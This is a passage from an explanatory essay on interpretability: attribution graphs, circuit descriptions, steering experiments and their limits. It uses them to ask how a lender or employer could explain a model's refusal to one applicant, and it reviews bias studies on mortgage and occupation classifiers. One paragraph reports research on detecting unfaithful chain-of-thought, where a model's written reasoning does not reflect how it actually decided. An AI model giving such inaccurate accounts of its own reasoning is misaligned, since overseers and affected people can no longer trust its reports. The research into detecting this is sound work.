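| "High loan-to-value" | "Unreliable borrower" | 1.5 × 0.4 | +0.6 |
| "Steady job" | "Unreliable borrower" | 3.5 × −0.2 | −0.7 |
| Error node | "Unreliable borrower" | | +0.3 |
| "Unreliable borrower" | Margin | 2.0 × −0.5 | −1.0 |
| "High loan-to-value" | Margin | 1.5 × −0.2 | −0.3 |
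| "Steady job" | Margin | 3.5 × 0.1 | +0.35 |
| "Rural place names" | Margin | 5.0 × −0.02 | −0.1 |
| Error node | Margin | | −0.15 |

The first four edges add up to 2.0, the activation of "unreliable borrower". The other five, with the baseline of +0.4, add up to the margin of −0.8. Pruning would probably drop "rural place names". A letter based on the rest might read:

> Our software rated you as an unreliable borrower, mainly because of your late payments. The size of your loan relative to the home's value strengthened that rating, and your steady job weakened it. The rating lowered your score by 1.0, which was enough to cause the refusal. The size of the loan separately lowered your score by 0.3. We can explain most, but not all, of the calculation.

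The list had one entry for the loan-to-value ratio, −0.6. The graph shows that half of that passes through "unreliable borrower", which the applicant could not have learned from the list. The applicant may accept that a large loan is risky for the lender and still object to a model that treats it as evidence of unreliability.

The graph also helps predict the effect of removing more than one feature. If the investigator removes "late payments", the input to "unreliable borrower" falls from 2.0 to 0.2, and the margin rises to +0.1, as expected from the list. Based on the list, removing "high loan-to-value" as well should raise the margin to +0.7. But the margin would reach only +0.5, because the input to "unreliable borrower" would fall to −0.4 and a feature's activation cannot go below zero.

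Some published graphs contain intermediate steps like this one. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. One path in the graph ran from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin", and another linked Dallas to Austin more directly. When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features in the model itself, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they instead suppressed "Texas" and activated the California features from a similar question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This suggests that the "Texas" features contributed to the original answer.

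An investigator could learn from running the same experiment on a refused mortgage application. They could find a feature for "reliable borrower" in an approved application, substitute it for "unreliable borrower" in the refused one, and see whether the model's answer changes.

The steps in a graph may not be ones a person would take. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, Ameisen and colleagues found that one path worked out the last digit while others estimated the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 in 36 made the model answer 98 instead of 95. The researchers could check a feature on every possible sum of two-digit numbers, and even here they found that labels they had written from ordinary text examples were often wrong. They had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" when it meant "6 plus 9". It would be at least as easy to confuse a feature for unreliable borrowers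 with one for people the text criticises.

### How closely a graph follows the model

Ameisen and colleagues tested how well graphs predict the original model's behaviour by removing each feature in turn on 20 prompts and recording the changes in later features. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graphs put all the effects in the right order of size. The comparison ignored whether an effect was an increase or a decrease. This is a good result for choosing what to investigate, but less adequate for a letter to one applicant, because an error about a single important edge could change the explanation.

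Another test applied the same small change to the copy and the original, then compared the effects in later layers. One layer later, the directions of the effects had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. The differences grew from layer to layer, and the mismatch was worse in size than in direction. An account of how "late payments" affects a feature one or two layers later is therefore more trustworthy than one of how it affects an answer dozens of layers away.

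The interventions in the case studies are also stronger than an applicant might assume. The researchers often had to set features to a negative multiple of their original activation to change the output, because setting them to zero did too little. In one acronym graph, reversing the sign of a feature that promotes the letter A barely affected the answer, and the effect was clear only at five times that strength. They also picked the range of layers in which an intervention had the largest effect. Experiments like these can establish that a path exists and the direction of its effect, but finding out whether the applicant would have been approved without the late-payments signal requires simply removing that signal.

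Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model did. The examples they published are successes, including a medical case involving preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy. The same rate may not hold for mortgage files, which are longer than most of these prompts and more alike. But a lender that promised every refused applicant a useful graph would be promising more than the researchers achieved on their own examples.

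### When the answer is a letter

One failure that Ameisen and colleagues describe is especially relevant to the invented application. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year the Second World War ended and offered three options, (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model correctly answered B. In the graph for that answer, the main path ran from a feature that is active on text following "(B)" to a feature that promotes the letter B. In effect, the model had copied the letter beside the right answer, and the graph didn't show how it knew that 1945 was right.

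The explanation is missing because the graph treats the model's attention pattern as fixed. At the last token, the model compares a list of numbers, the query, with another list at each earlier token, the key, and draws most on the tokens that match best. The choice of B happened largely in this matching. The graph includes the information that attention brings forward, but not how the matching determines which tokens it comes from. The researchers later found three features that are active on the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these were crucial to the answer. They suspect that the features draw the model's attention to that option, but describe this as partly conjecture.

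A mortgage decision answered with A for approve or B for deny has the same form, so its graph may have the same gap. This is an inference, since Ameisen and colleagues did not trace a loan decision. Suppose the last token draws on the phrase "A for approve" with weight $p_A$ and on "B for deny" with weight $p_B$, and that these weights alone determine the margin:

$$\text{margin}=2(p_A-p_B)=2(0.3-0.7)=-0.8$$

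Suppose also that the late payments shift attention towards "B for deny", and that without them the weights would be 0.55 and 0.45. The margin would then be +0.2, and the model would approve. A standard graph fixes the weights at 0.3 and 0.7, so it has an edge from each phrase but no path from the late payments. The applicant would read in the letter that the software answered B because it relied mainly on the words "B for deny".

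Testing the graph in the usual way would not reveal the problem, because Ameisen and colleagues keep the attention pattern fixed in their interventions too. Removing "late payments" from the original model and letting it recompute attention would raise the margin by 1.0. An investigator could therefore remove each important feature twice, once with attention fixed and once with it recomputed. A large difference between the two results would suggest that the decision depends on something the graph leaves out. On this point, a list of measured effects can be more informative than a graph, even though it shows no intermediate steps.

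The graph may also explain more in the mortgage case than in the history question. In the history question, the right answer was already in the text, next to its letter, and the model only had to find it. The loan file doesn't contain a verdict, so the model has to work one out, and features like "unreliable borrower" may then promote B directly, as in the invented graph. A lender could make this more likely by asking for the word "approve" or "deny" instead of a letter. The graph would still not show why the model drew more on the late payments than on the steady job.

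### Features that stayed inactive

A standard attribution graph contains only active features, so it can omit a feature whose suppression affected the decision. Ameisen and colleagues give an example from their work on why models invent facts. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the model confidently answers a question about a famous person, it does so partly because the "can't answer" features are inactive. They don't appear in the graph because a feature with zero activation has outgoing edges of zero.

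The mortgage model might have a "minor lapse" feature that usually raises the margin when someone has missed only a payment or two. If the large loan suppressed this feature, the applicant would have lost leniency that other people received. The graph would show the late payments counting against the applicant, but it would not show the missing leniency.

Researchers can add an inactive feature to a graph if they already suspect that it matters. To find candidates, Ameisen and colleagues compared pairs of prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about an invented "Michael Batkin", and studied the features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair, even if they were inactive on the other. For a mortgage decision, the natural comparison is a similar file that the model approved. The choice of file matters because comparing with a borrower who has a smaller loan may reveal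 a different suppressed feature than comparing with one who has never paid late.

### Later work on circuit tracing

Researchers have since made progress on attention. In one study from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 129 two-option questions by letter and got them all right. When the researchers began each question with a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48%. They traced the drop to harm-detection features on the key side, which combined with a refusal feature on the query side to reduce the model's attention to the correct option. Steering against that single refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%.

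Anthropic presents these results as preliminary, but they support the worry about letters. A sentence elsewhere in the text changed which letter the model chose, through the part of the computation that standard graphs leave out. The results also suggest that investigators can find such causes if they look at attention directly.

A more general solution would give attention its own features. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes separate transcoders for the queries and keys of GPT-2, with about 10 to 20 features active at each token. An edge could then show that a feature at the last token and a feature on the late payments together increased attention between those tokens. The difficulty is the number of feature pairs. With 20 features on each side, one pair of tokens has 400 feature pairs, and the last token of a 200-token application has about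 80,000 at every layer.

Software can now also do the labelling and grouping that people used to do by hand. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) first builds a profile of each unit in a graph, which records the input words the unit depends on and the possible answers it promotes. It then groups units with similar profiles. One language model writes a description of each group, and a second model uses that description to predict the group's profile. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real profiles.

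The researchers tried this on questions like the one about Dallas, using Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Machine-written descriptions of what the groups depended on scored 0.77 on average, compared with 0.78 for descriptions written by people. For descriptions of what the groups promoted, the machine scored 0.81 and people scored 0.65. A lender could not study thousands of refusals by hand, so graphs would probably need this kind of automation to be of any use in ordinary lending. But attention is still missing from the graphs, because ADAG also treats the attention pattern as fixed. People still choose the number of groups, and in the mortgage case that choice could decide whether "late payments" and "high loan-to-value" appear as two considerations or one.

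Arora and colleagues traced individual neurons instead of features from a transcoder, and *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) argues for doing so in general. Most neurons in the recent open model it studied, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, had one main role, and switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations made the model only slightly worse at predicting text. Given a machine-written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That test is fairly easy, since a mortgage file differs from random text in many ways.

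In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers have misread the main evidence that networks pack many unrelated concepts into few neurons, though he calls this a working hypothesis. If he is right, investigators could trace a decision through the model itself instead of an imperfect copy whose errors need their own nodes in the graph, but they would still have to explain attention.

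Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but a graph explains only one token at a time. If a model writes a page about the applicant and then the letter B, the graph for B may lead back mostly to the page's last sentence, and explaining the page would take many more graphs. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, reduce the work by tracing only a few informative tokens in each sentence. They compare the resulting graphs with the written reasoning and use the mismatch to flag reasoning that may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Their method scores the mismatch but doesn't produce a corrected explanation that a lender could pass on.

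Some tools look only for intermediate concepts, without building a graph. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes the J++ lens, which translates a model's internal state at a given layer into words and finds the concepts the model uses in its reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did. An investigator could use it to check whether anything like "unreliable borrower" was present before the model answered, but it would not show which parts of the file had led to that concept.

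Meanwhile, two of the leading teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al.) described how Google DeepMind's team had turned to more practical problems. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic, from breaking models down into components and their interactions to work that should improve safety within about 18 months. One of Lindsey's reasons is a growing need to investigate particular cases in which a model did something unwanted. Investigators often need to find out what in the situation drove the model's decision, which a refused applicant also wants to know. But his examples include cyberattacks on real systems, and a single mortgage refusal usually cannot justify the weeks of specialists' time that such an incident can.

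## What a circuit description says about a kind of decision

An attribution graph covers one application. A circuit description covers many. It is the claim that whenever a model makes decisions of a certain kind, the same connected parts do most of the work. Marks and colleagues arrive at such a claim by averaging. They take a set of texts, estimate every feature's effect at every token, and compute

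$$\bar{e}_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t} e_{i,t}(x_n)$$

Here $e_{i,t}(x_n)$ is the effect of feature $i$ at token $t$ of text $x_n$, and $N$ is the number of texts. The circuit includes the features whose average is large enough, positive or negative. The researchers choose the connections between features in a similar way.

To check a circuit, they leave it running and replace everything else in the model with its average value. They then calculate

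$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(M)$ is the full model's average score on the task, $m(C)$ is the average with only the circuit intact, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the average with everything replaced. A result of 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the whole model. When Pythia-70M had to choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are", fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of its performance. With single neurons, it took about 1,500 to account for half.

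### Like cases and exceptions

A general account can help an applicant check whether the model handles similar applications in the same way, which one graph cannot show. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) sets two conditions for a useful circuit. It should be consistent, meaning that most of its parts recur in individual examples of the task, and specific, meaning that unrelated tasks have different circuits. Circuits made of large components, such as whole MLP blocks, met only the first condition, while circuits made of single neurons met only the second. A lender could truthfully tell every applicant that the same MLP blocks had handled all the applications, but those blocks probably also handle unrelated tasks such as grammar.

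Averaging can also hide what happened to a particular person. A feature that determines the outcome in only a few cases can have too small an average effect to be included in the circuit. Le Bail and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only the texts where a concept was active. Effects in opposite directions can cancel out. If a "self-employed" feature lowers the margin by 0.5 for half the applicants and raises it by 0.5 for the rest, its average effect is zero.

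The faithfulness score is also built from averages, so a circuit can score high and still fail on individual inputs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a well-known language-model circuit failed systematically on some ordinary inputs.

The model may also have used a different mechanism for one applicant than for most others. Marks and colleagues found two separate mechanisms behind Pythia's prediction of the word "to". One responded to words that "to" can directly follow, as in "they were excited to", and the other to grammatical objects, as in "they asked us to". Similarly, a mortgage model might refuse some people over their payment history and others over the size of the loan. A single circuit would include both mechanisms without showing which one the model had used for a given applicant.

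*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) proposes first grouping the examples that the model processes similarly, then finding one circuit per group. The study found that circuits from different variants of a task could share few connections and work poorly on each other's variants. A lender using this method could tell applicants which group they fell into, but it would have to examine each file to find out.

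### A classifier that learned gender instead of profession

The best worked example is *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), which collected 397,340 online biographies covering 28 occupations and trained classifiers to infer each person's occupation from the text. Recruiters look for this information on candidates' websites, so a surgeon could miss out on a job offer if a system fails to recognise their occupation.

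One occupation classifier recognised 71% of male surgeons but only 54.5% of female ones. Removing first names and swapping words such as "he" and "she" changed the predicted occupation for between 4.6% and 12.2% of biographies, depending on the classifier. Training without these words narrowed the gaps between men and women but did not close them, because words such as "husband" and "women" still indicated gender.

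Marks and colleagues used these biographies to create a deliberately extreme case. They trained a simple classifier on Pythia-70M's internal states, using only male professors and female nurses, so it could get every training example right from gender alone. They then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. It got the profession right 61.9% of the time. In 87.4% of cases, it answered "professor" for a man or "nurse" for a woman.

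These two figures are enough to work out how it treated different people. Let $s$ be its accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and $t$ its accuracy on male nurses and female professors. A correct answer matches gender in the first case and a wrong answer matches it in the second, so

$$\frac{s+t}{2}=0.619,\qquad \frac{s+(1-t)}{2}=0.874$$

The solution is $s = 99.3\%$ and $t = 24.5\%$. The classifier was almost always right about people who resembled its training examples and wrong about three-quarters of the others.

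The circuit for this classifier had 67 features. The researchers inspected each one by looking at the texts that activated it most and the words it promoted. Many detected gendered pronouns or names. One was active on female-related words in women's biographies and promoted "husband" and "née". A few concerned the person's work, including one for nursing terms such as "RN" and one for science and academia. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to the task and removed them.

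Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and the match with gender fell to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected of a classifier that ignores gender. Accuracy on the lowest-scoring of the four groups rose from 24.4% to 76.0%. The researchers then retrained the classifier on the original one-sided biographies, with the 55 features still removed, and accuracy on profession reached 93.1%. This was about the same as the 93.0% scored by a classifier trained on balanced data, although the researchers had used no labelled examples of male nurses or female professors.

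If an employer had used the original classifier, a male nurse whom it misclassified could have received a letter like this:

> Our software classified you as a professor. We trained it only on male professors and female nurses, and it relies heavily on words that indicate gender, such as "he" and men's names. It misclassifies about three in four male nurses. When we remove its sensitivity to these words, and to other things we consider irrelevant, it classifies at least three in four correctly.

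The letter reveals a defect that affects everyone in his position, so it may be more useful to him than a graph of his own case. He could complain on behalf of other male nurses, and the employer could not dismiss the error as a one-off.

It doesn't prove that gender decided his case. Gender very probably did, since the classifier made almost no mistakes about female nurses, but men's and women's biographies can differ in more than pronouns. His might describe ten years of university teaching. To find out, the employer would have to run his biography again without the 55 features. If the answer changed to "nurse", at least one of those features made the difference.

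### Where the judgement came from

The circuit showed that the classifier used gendered words, but people had to judge that it should not. They could not have learned this from the training data, because gender predicted the right answer perfectly there. According to Marks and colleagues, unintended signals are a problem because they are unintended, however well they predict. If the task had been to guess whether to address someone as "Mr" or "Ms", the same circuit would have been acceptable, and the nursing feature would have been the one to remove.

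The researchers' judgement worked well. For comparison, they used the balanced data to find the 55 features that contributed most to the match with gender, and removed those. Accuracy on profession was the same, 88.5%, but accuracy for the worst-treated group was only 62.9%, compared with 76.0% when the researchers chose the features themselves. They could choose only because they understood the features. When they tried the same procedure with single neurons, they could interpret almost none of them and gave up.

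Most of these choices were easy, but others would not be. The word "women" in a nurse's biography may indicate the nurse's gender or that the nurse specializes in women's health. A feature active on that word would mix information an employer is allowed to consider with information it is not. Sorting out such cases requires a standard for what is relevant, which the network does not contain.

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment on larger models. Their method, CircuitLasso, does not intervene on features to find the important ones. It fits a classifier that predicts the profession $y$ from the feature activations $z$ at one layer, choosing the coefficients $A$ that minimise

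$$\text{prediction error}(y, A^{\top}z)+\lambda\sum_i |A_i|$$

The second term keeps the list of features short, as in autoencoder training. People still read the list and pick out the features related to gender. On Gemma-2-9B, the computation took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for the earlier method, not counting the time people spent reading.

| Model and version | Profession correct | Answer matches gender | Worst-treated group |
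|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Gender features removed | 90.5% | 50.1% | 75.8% |
| Removed and retrained | 94.2% | 50.6% | 88.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, original | 69.6% | 79.5% | 4.1% |
| Gender features removed | 77.5% | 50.7% | 50.5% |
| Removed and retrained | 95.1% | 52.8% | 92.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, original | 70.8% | 78.2% | 23.4% |
| Gender features removed | 81.5% | 50.3% | 69.8% |
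| Removed and retrained | 96.9% | 50.5% | 91.5% |

Removing the gender features reduced the match with gender to about 50% in every model, but the two Gemma classifiers still misclassified roughly one person in five. By the calculation used earlier, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy rose from about 43% to 81% for male nurses and female professors, but fell from 99% to 82% for male professors and female nurses. Without the gender features, the classifier no longer recognised some female nurses. An employer's announcement that it has removed gender from its software therefore doesn't show that the software now decides on good grounds.

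Retraining largely solved the problem, but the new classifier would need its own explanation. People can also make the same judgement before training. In one comparison method, the classifier could use only a text's similarity to 20 keywords that researchers had chosen, such as "hospital" and "tenure". It reached 90.1% and 94.7% on the two Gemma models without anyone inspecting a circuit.

CircuitLasso's lists also have to be treated carefully as explanations, because the method finds features that vary with the answer. Yin and colleagues warn against reading its connections as exact causal effects. In a circuit for GPT-2, a feature for words ending in "-self" was connected to one for hunger and thirst, probably because the two often occurred in the same sentences. Like Tatsat and Shater's decision tree, the classifier in the biography experiment explains only its own answers.

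### Many circuits for one behaviour

Marks and colleagues present one circuit for their classifier, but another might have fitted its behaviour equally well. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that explanations of neural networks are not identifiable in this sense by the field's usual tests.

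The researchers began with a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, a function of two inputs that gives 1 when exactly one input is 1. A lender could use such a function to flag files in which two employment records disagree. The researchers tested every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a simple logical operation, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

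The researchers also started with a procedure and looked for it in the network. Different procedures can raise the same flag when exactly one of two records shows a job. One checks that at least one record shows a job and that they do not both show one. Another checks whether the first record shows a job and the second does not, or the reverse. To test whether a network follows a given procedure, researchers copy part of its internal state from a run on one input into a run on another, and check that the output changes as it would if the network followed the procedure. Méloux and colleagues tried two procedures and found 159 places in the network where one or the other passed this test perfectly, and each passed in at least one place.

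The median number of rival circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. No network had exactly one reading. Teaching a network several tasks at once reduced the number of readings, at least up to four tasks, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. The researchers also trained a bigger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

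These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, but argue that someone would have to show why. Later evidence suggests that language models have the same problem. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied questions that need two steps, such as one leading from *The Lion King* to its hero Simba and then to the villain Scar. Copying the values of 12 neurons from a question about the first step often made the model prefer the intermediate answer, Simba. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Among the questions where copying all 12 changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it in 3 of 10 cases in one language model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in a third.

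Such alternatives were more common when the model was less sure. They existed for 13 of 15 questions with a margin below 4, and for 4 of 13 with a higher margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results, so this pattern is only tentative. If it also holds for lending, close decisions, like the invented refusal at −0.8, would be the most likely to have rival explanations.

### Narrowing down the accounts

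Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the smallest circuit, the simplest way to choose among rival explanations, did not narrow them to one. It would also be odd to reject a completely different explanation just because it involved one more neuron.

Stricter tests are more promising, as another of Yavuz's experiments shows. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's margin on questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons changed almost nothing, so by the usual standard the first 12 mattered to the answer. But when Yavuz gave them the values they had on other capital questions, the margin barely changed, because their output was nearly the same whatever the question. A lender could apply this test by replacing a feature's activation with its value from other applicants' files instead of zero. If the model's output doesn't change, the feature probably doesn't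 help explain why this applicant was treated differently.

Méloux and colleagues also suggest requiring each account to show that the parts it leaves out make no causal difference, and checking it against several kinds of evidence. They leave open whether any set of tests would rule out all but one account. On a pragmatic view, rival circuits are harmless as long as each one lets people predict and control the model. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make identical predictions, and physicists use whichever suits the problem.

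That is reasonable for an engineer, but a refused applicant may receive only one of the accounts. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much the choice of analysis can matter. The EU's AI Act gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations". Mahale wrote fixed rules for turning a circuit into a statement for regulators or for such a person, and studied GPT-2's ability to work out who receives something in a sentence. Mahale varied seven technical choices, using only options from published software, and 7,561 combinations produced a circuit.

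The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. The statements for regulators differed in 73.2% of pairs, and of the two most common statements, one attributed the behaviour to the model's early layers and the other to its late layers. The simplest statement for an affected person had only two possible versions, but it still differed in 39.5% of pairs. The most influential choice was how to score a circuit, and even when that was standardised, the statements for regulators differed in 59.4% of pairs.

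Much of the disagreement came from comparing circuits of very different sizes. Among circuits of equal size, the figure for regulators fell to about 27%, and randomly chosen circuits did worse. Mahale also tested only one task on one small model. Even so, 27% is a lot of disagreement for a statement meant to describe how a system works.

Bayat Makou and colleagues offer a more optimistic interpretation. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits differed but worked equally well on each other's words. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most word groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers recommend repeating the search and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) has a related aim: to guarantee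 that a circuit stays stable when the examples used to find it change.

Mahale checked whether the GPT-2 circuits were also interchangeable, in which case they should have got the same sentences right. Two circuits agreed on 60% of sentences, hardly more than expected by chance given how often each was right. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the method fixed, while Mahale mostly changed the method. A lender who repeats a search with one method may therefore become more confident in the result than an outside analyst's findings with another method would support.

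### "This is how you were classified"

A competing explanation matters to a person when it would change what they could object to. Suppose the mortgage model's "unreliable borrower" feature could equally well be labelled "overstretched borrower", because both descriptions fit every file the lender has checked. The late-payments signal was decisive under either label, but an applicant could answer "unreliable" with a record of punctual rent payments and "overstretched" with proof of a pay rise.

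The lender could look for a file that separates the two readings, such as one from a wealthy person who often forgets to pay. If the feature is active on that file, "overstretched" is the wrong label. This check isn't possible for Méloux and colleagues' XOR network, because there are only four combinations of inputs and every remaining explanation fits all of them. Mortgage files vary far more, so a lender has more chances to rule explanations out, but it also has a much larger network to explain.

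The letter to the male nurse is less vulnerable to a rival circuit. Its main claim is that gendered words influenced the classifier, and the evidence is the error rate among male nurses and the improvement after the researchers removed the features. A rival circuit would have to reproduce both results, so it might trace the influence of gender through different features, but it would not show that gender had no influence.

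Mahale proposes a rule that could help a lender decide what to tell an applicant in a letter. The lender would list the analyses that a competent person could defend, run them all, and make a statement only if enough of them, say 80%, support it. The rule might allow "Your late payments counted against you" but not "Our software rated you as unreliable," which the lender would then have to leave out or include with a warning that other analyses disagree.

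## When a model represents a trait without relying on it

The occupation classifier contained information about gender and relied on it, but a model can also contain information about a trait without using it. Suppose the invented mortgage file includes a name that is more common among Black Americans than among White Americans, and the refused applicant asks whether race played a part. The applicant could be asking about any of four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

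| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model represents race | Its internal state differs systematically between identical files with names associated with different races |
| Race changed this decision | This file gets the other answer when only the signals of race change |
| Race changes decisions on average | Approval rates differ across many such pairs of files |
| Race could change decisions if someone altered the model | Decisions change after an intervention inside the model |

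### Changing only the name

A human official cannot decide the same file twice as if for the first time, so nobody can observe what the official would have done with another name on it. With a language model, this is easy. As Cook and Kazinnik (2025) point out in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, a model that runs without random sampling always gives the same output for the same text. An investigator can therefore change one detail and attribute any change in the margin to it:

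$$\text{effect of the name}=m(x)-m(x')$$

Here $x$ is the file and $x'$ is the same file with a different name.

Tripathy and Buckmann ran this test on their 1,500 pairs of applications, using 15 names associated with Black Americans and 15 associated with White Americans. Gemma approved 409 applications with White-associated names (27.27%) and 407 with Black-associated names (27.13%). It gave different answers within 22 pairs, approving only the White-named applicant in 12 and only the Black-named applicant in 10. A 12–10 split could easily arise by chance, so the experiment provides no evidence that race changed Gemma's decisions on average.

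The name still mattered in those 22 pairs, because Gemma approved one applicant and refused another who was identical except for the name. A lender could truthfully tell the refused applicant that approval rates are equal, even though they were denied a mortgage because of a name. But this doesn't prove that race was the cause, since swapping one White-associated name for another might also change the decision on a very close application.

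Tripathy and Buckmann found similarly equal treatment in two other models, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3.1 8B, but other experiments have found gaps. Cook and Kazinnik gave a 7-billion-weight model from Mistral only a man's race and credit score and asked what interest rate to offer. The model proposed higher rates for Black men, mostly at scores below 600. When they asked whether to approve the loan, it was more confident about approving Black men in that range, so even the direction of a gap can depend on the question.

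Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* reproduces the abstract of a study that used real loan application data. Models from three developers recommended denying Black applicants more often than otherwise identical White applicants, but the gap in approvals disappeared when the researchers told the models to make unbiased decisions. A lender therefore needs to test its own model with its own instructions.

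### The difference inside the model

To see whether Gemma represented race at all, Tripathy and Buckmann compared its internal states at the last token of each application. They subtracted the state for the White-named version from the state for the Black-named version and averaged the results at each layer:

$$\mu^{\ell}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\left(h^{\ell}_{i,\text{Black}}-h^{\ell}_{i,\text{White}}\right)$$

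The length of this average difference grew from near zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. Pairs of names from the same racial group produced a much smaller difference. This is good evidence for the first claim, that the model represents race or something closely tied to it. But the difference was only about 1% of the size of the state in the two layers where the researchers compared the two.

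Information can be present in a network without affecting its output. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example from networks that solve puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. The researchers could read facts about a puzzle from a network's internal state, but removing the directions that carried those facts changed the network's behaviour only slightly.

Tripathy and Buckmann therefore tried steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the internal state to see how the output changes:

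$$\tilde{h}^{\ell}=h^{\ell}+\alpha\,\mu^{\ell}$$

They selected 100 pairs and added between 5 and 40 times the average difference. Gemma had originally approved 32 of the White-named applicants in these pairs. The strongest setting, applied in layers 18 to 24, turned almost all of these approvals into refusals. Steering refused Black-named applications in the opposite direction produced few approvals. In Qwen2.5, steering mainly reversed decisions about Black-named applicants. In Llama, steering disrupted the output so much that the model no longer reliably favoured either of the two permitted letters.

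*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the usual argument for taking such experiments seriously, which is that if pushing along a direction consistently changes a behaviour, that is evidence that whatever the direction represents influences the behaviour. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that training taught Gemma to suppress its association between race and creditworthiness without removing it. An audit of outputs alone would miss this. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) makes a similar argument about models whose internal representation of a user's competence shifted with demographic information, even when behavioural tests showed limited effects.

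### Forty times the usual difference

If the average difference is about 1% of the state, 40 times that difference is about 40%. Changing a name on a form is unlikely to change the state that much. Individual pairs probably differ by more than the average, because the peculiarities of particular names cancel out in averaging, but steering at this strength still puts the model in a state that ordinary applications may never produce.

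A toy model shows why this matters. Let $r$ be the strength of the race signal, 0 for a White-associated name and 1 for a Black-associated name, and let the margin for some application be

$$m=0.6-0.1\,\max(0,\;r-10)$$

With either name, $r$ is well below 10, so the last term is zero and the model approves with a margin of 0.6. If an investigator adds 40 to $r$ for the White-named applicant, the margin falls to 0.6 − 3.0 = −2.4 and the model refuses. Subtracting 40 changes nothing. Much like Gemma, this model would treat the two groups equally but reverse its approvals under strong steering in one direction only, even though race would never have affected a real decision.

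Tripathy and Buckmann's explanation could also be right. Suppose one part of the model penalises the race signal and another part cancels the penalty, up to a limit:

$$m=0.6-0.1\,r+0.1\,\min(r,\;10)$$

This is the same function written differently, so the two models give the same margin at every value of $r$, and steering along $r$ could not distinguish them. An investigator would have to find the part that does the cancelling, which only the second model has, and switch it off while leaving $r$ at its ordinary value. Black-named applicants would then lose 0.1 in that model.

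Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) describe a similar case in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Their network has three units and sorts inputs into two groups. When they add the average difference between the groups to an input from the second group, the network reclassifies it into the first. For one input, this happens entirely through a unit that is inactive for every genuine member of either group, so the intervention has the expected result but reveals nothing about how the network normally reaches it. They also find that several common kinds of intervention push the states of larger networks outside their normal range, though they stress that this is sometimes harmless.

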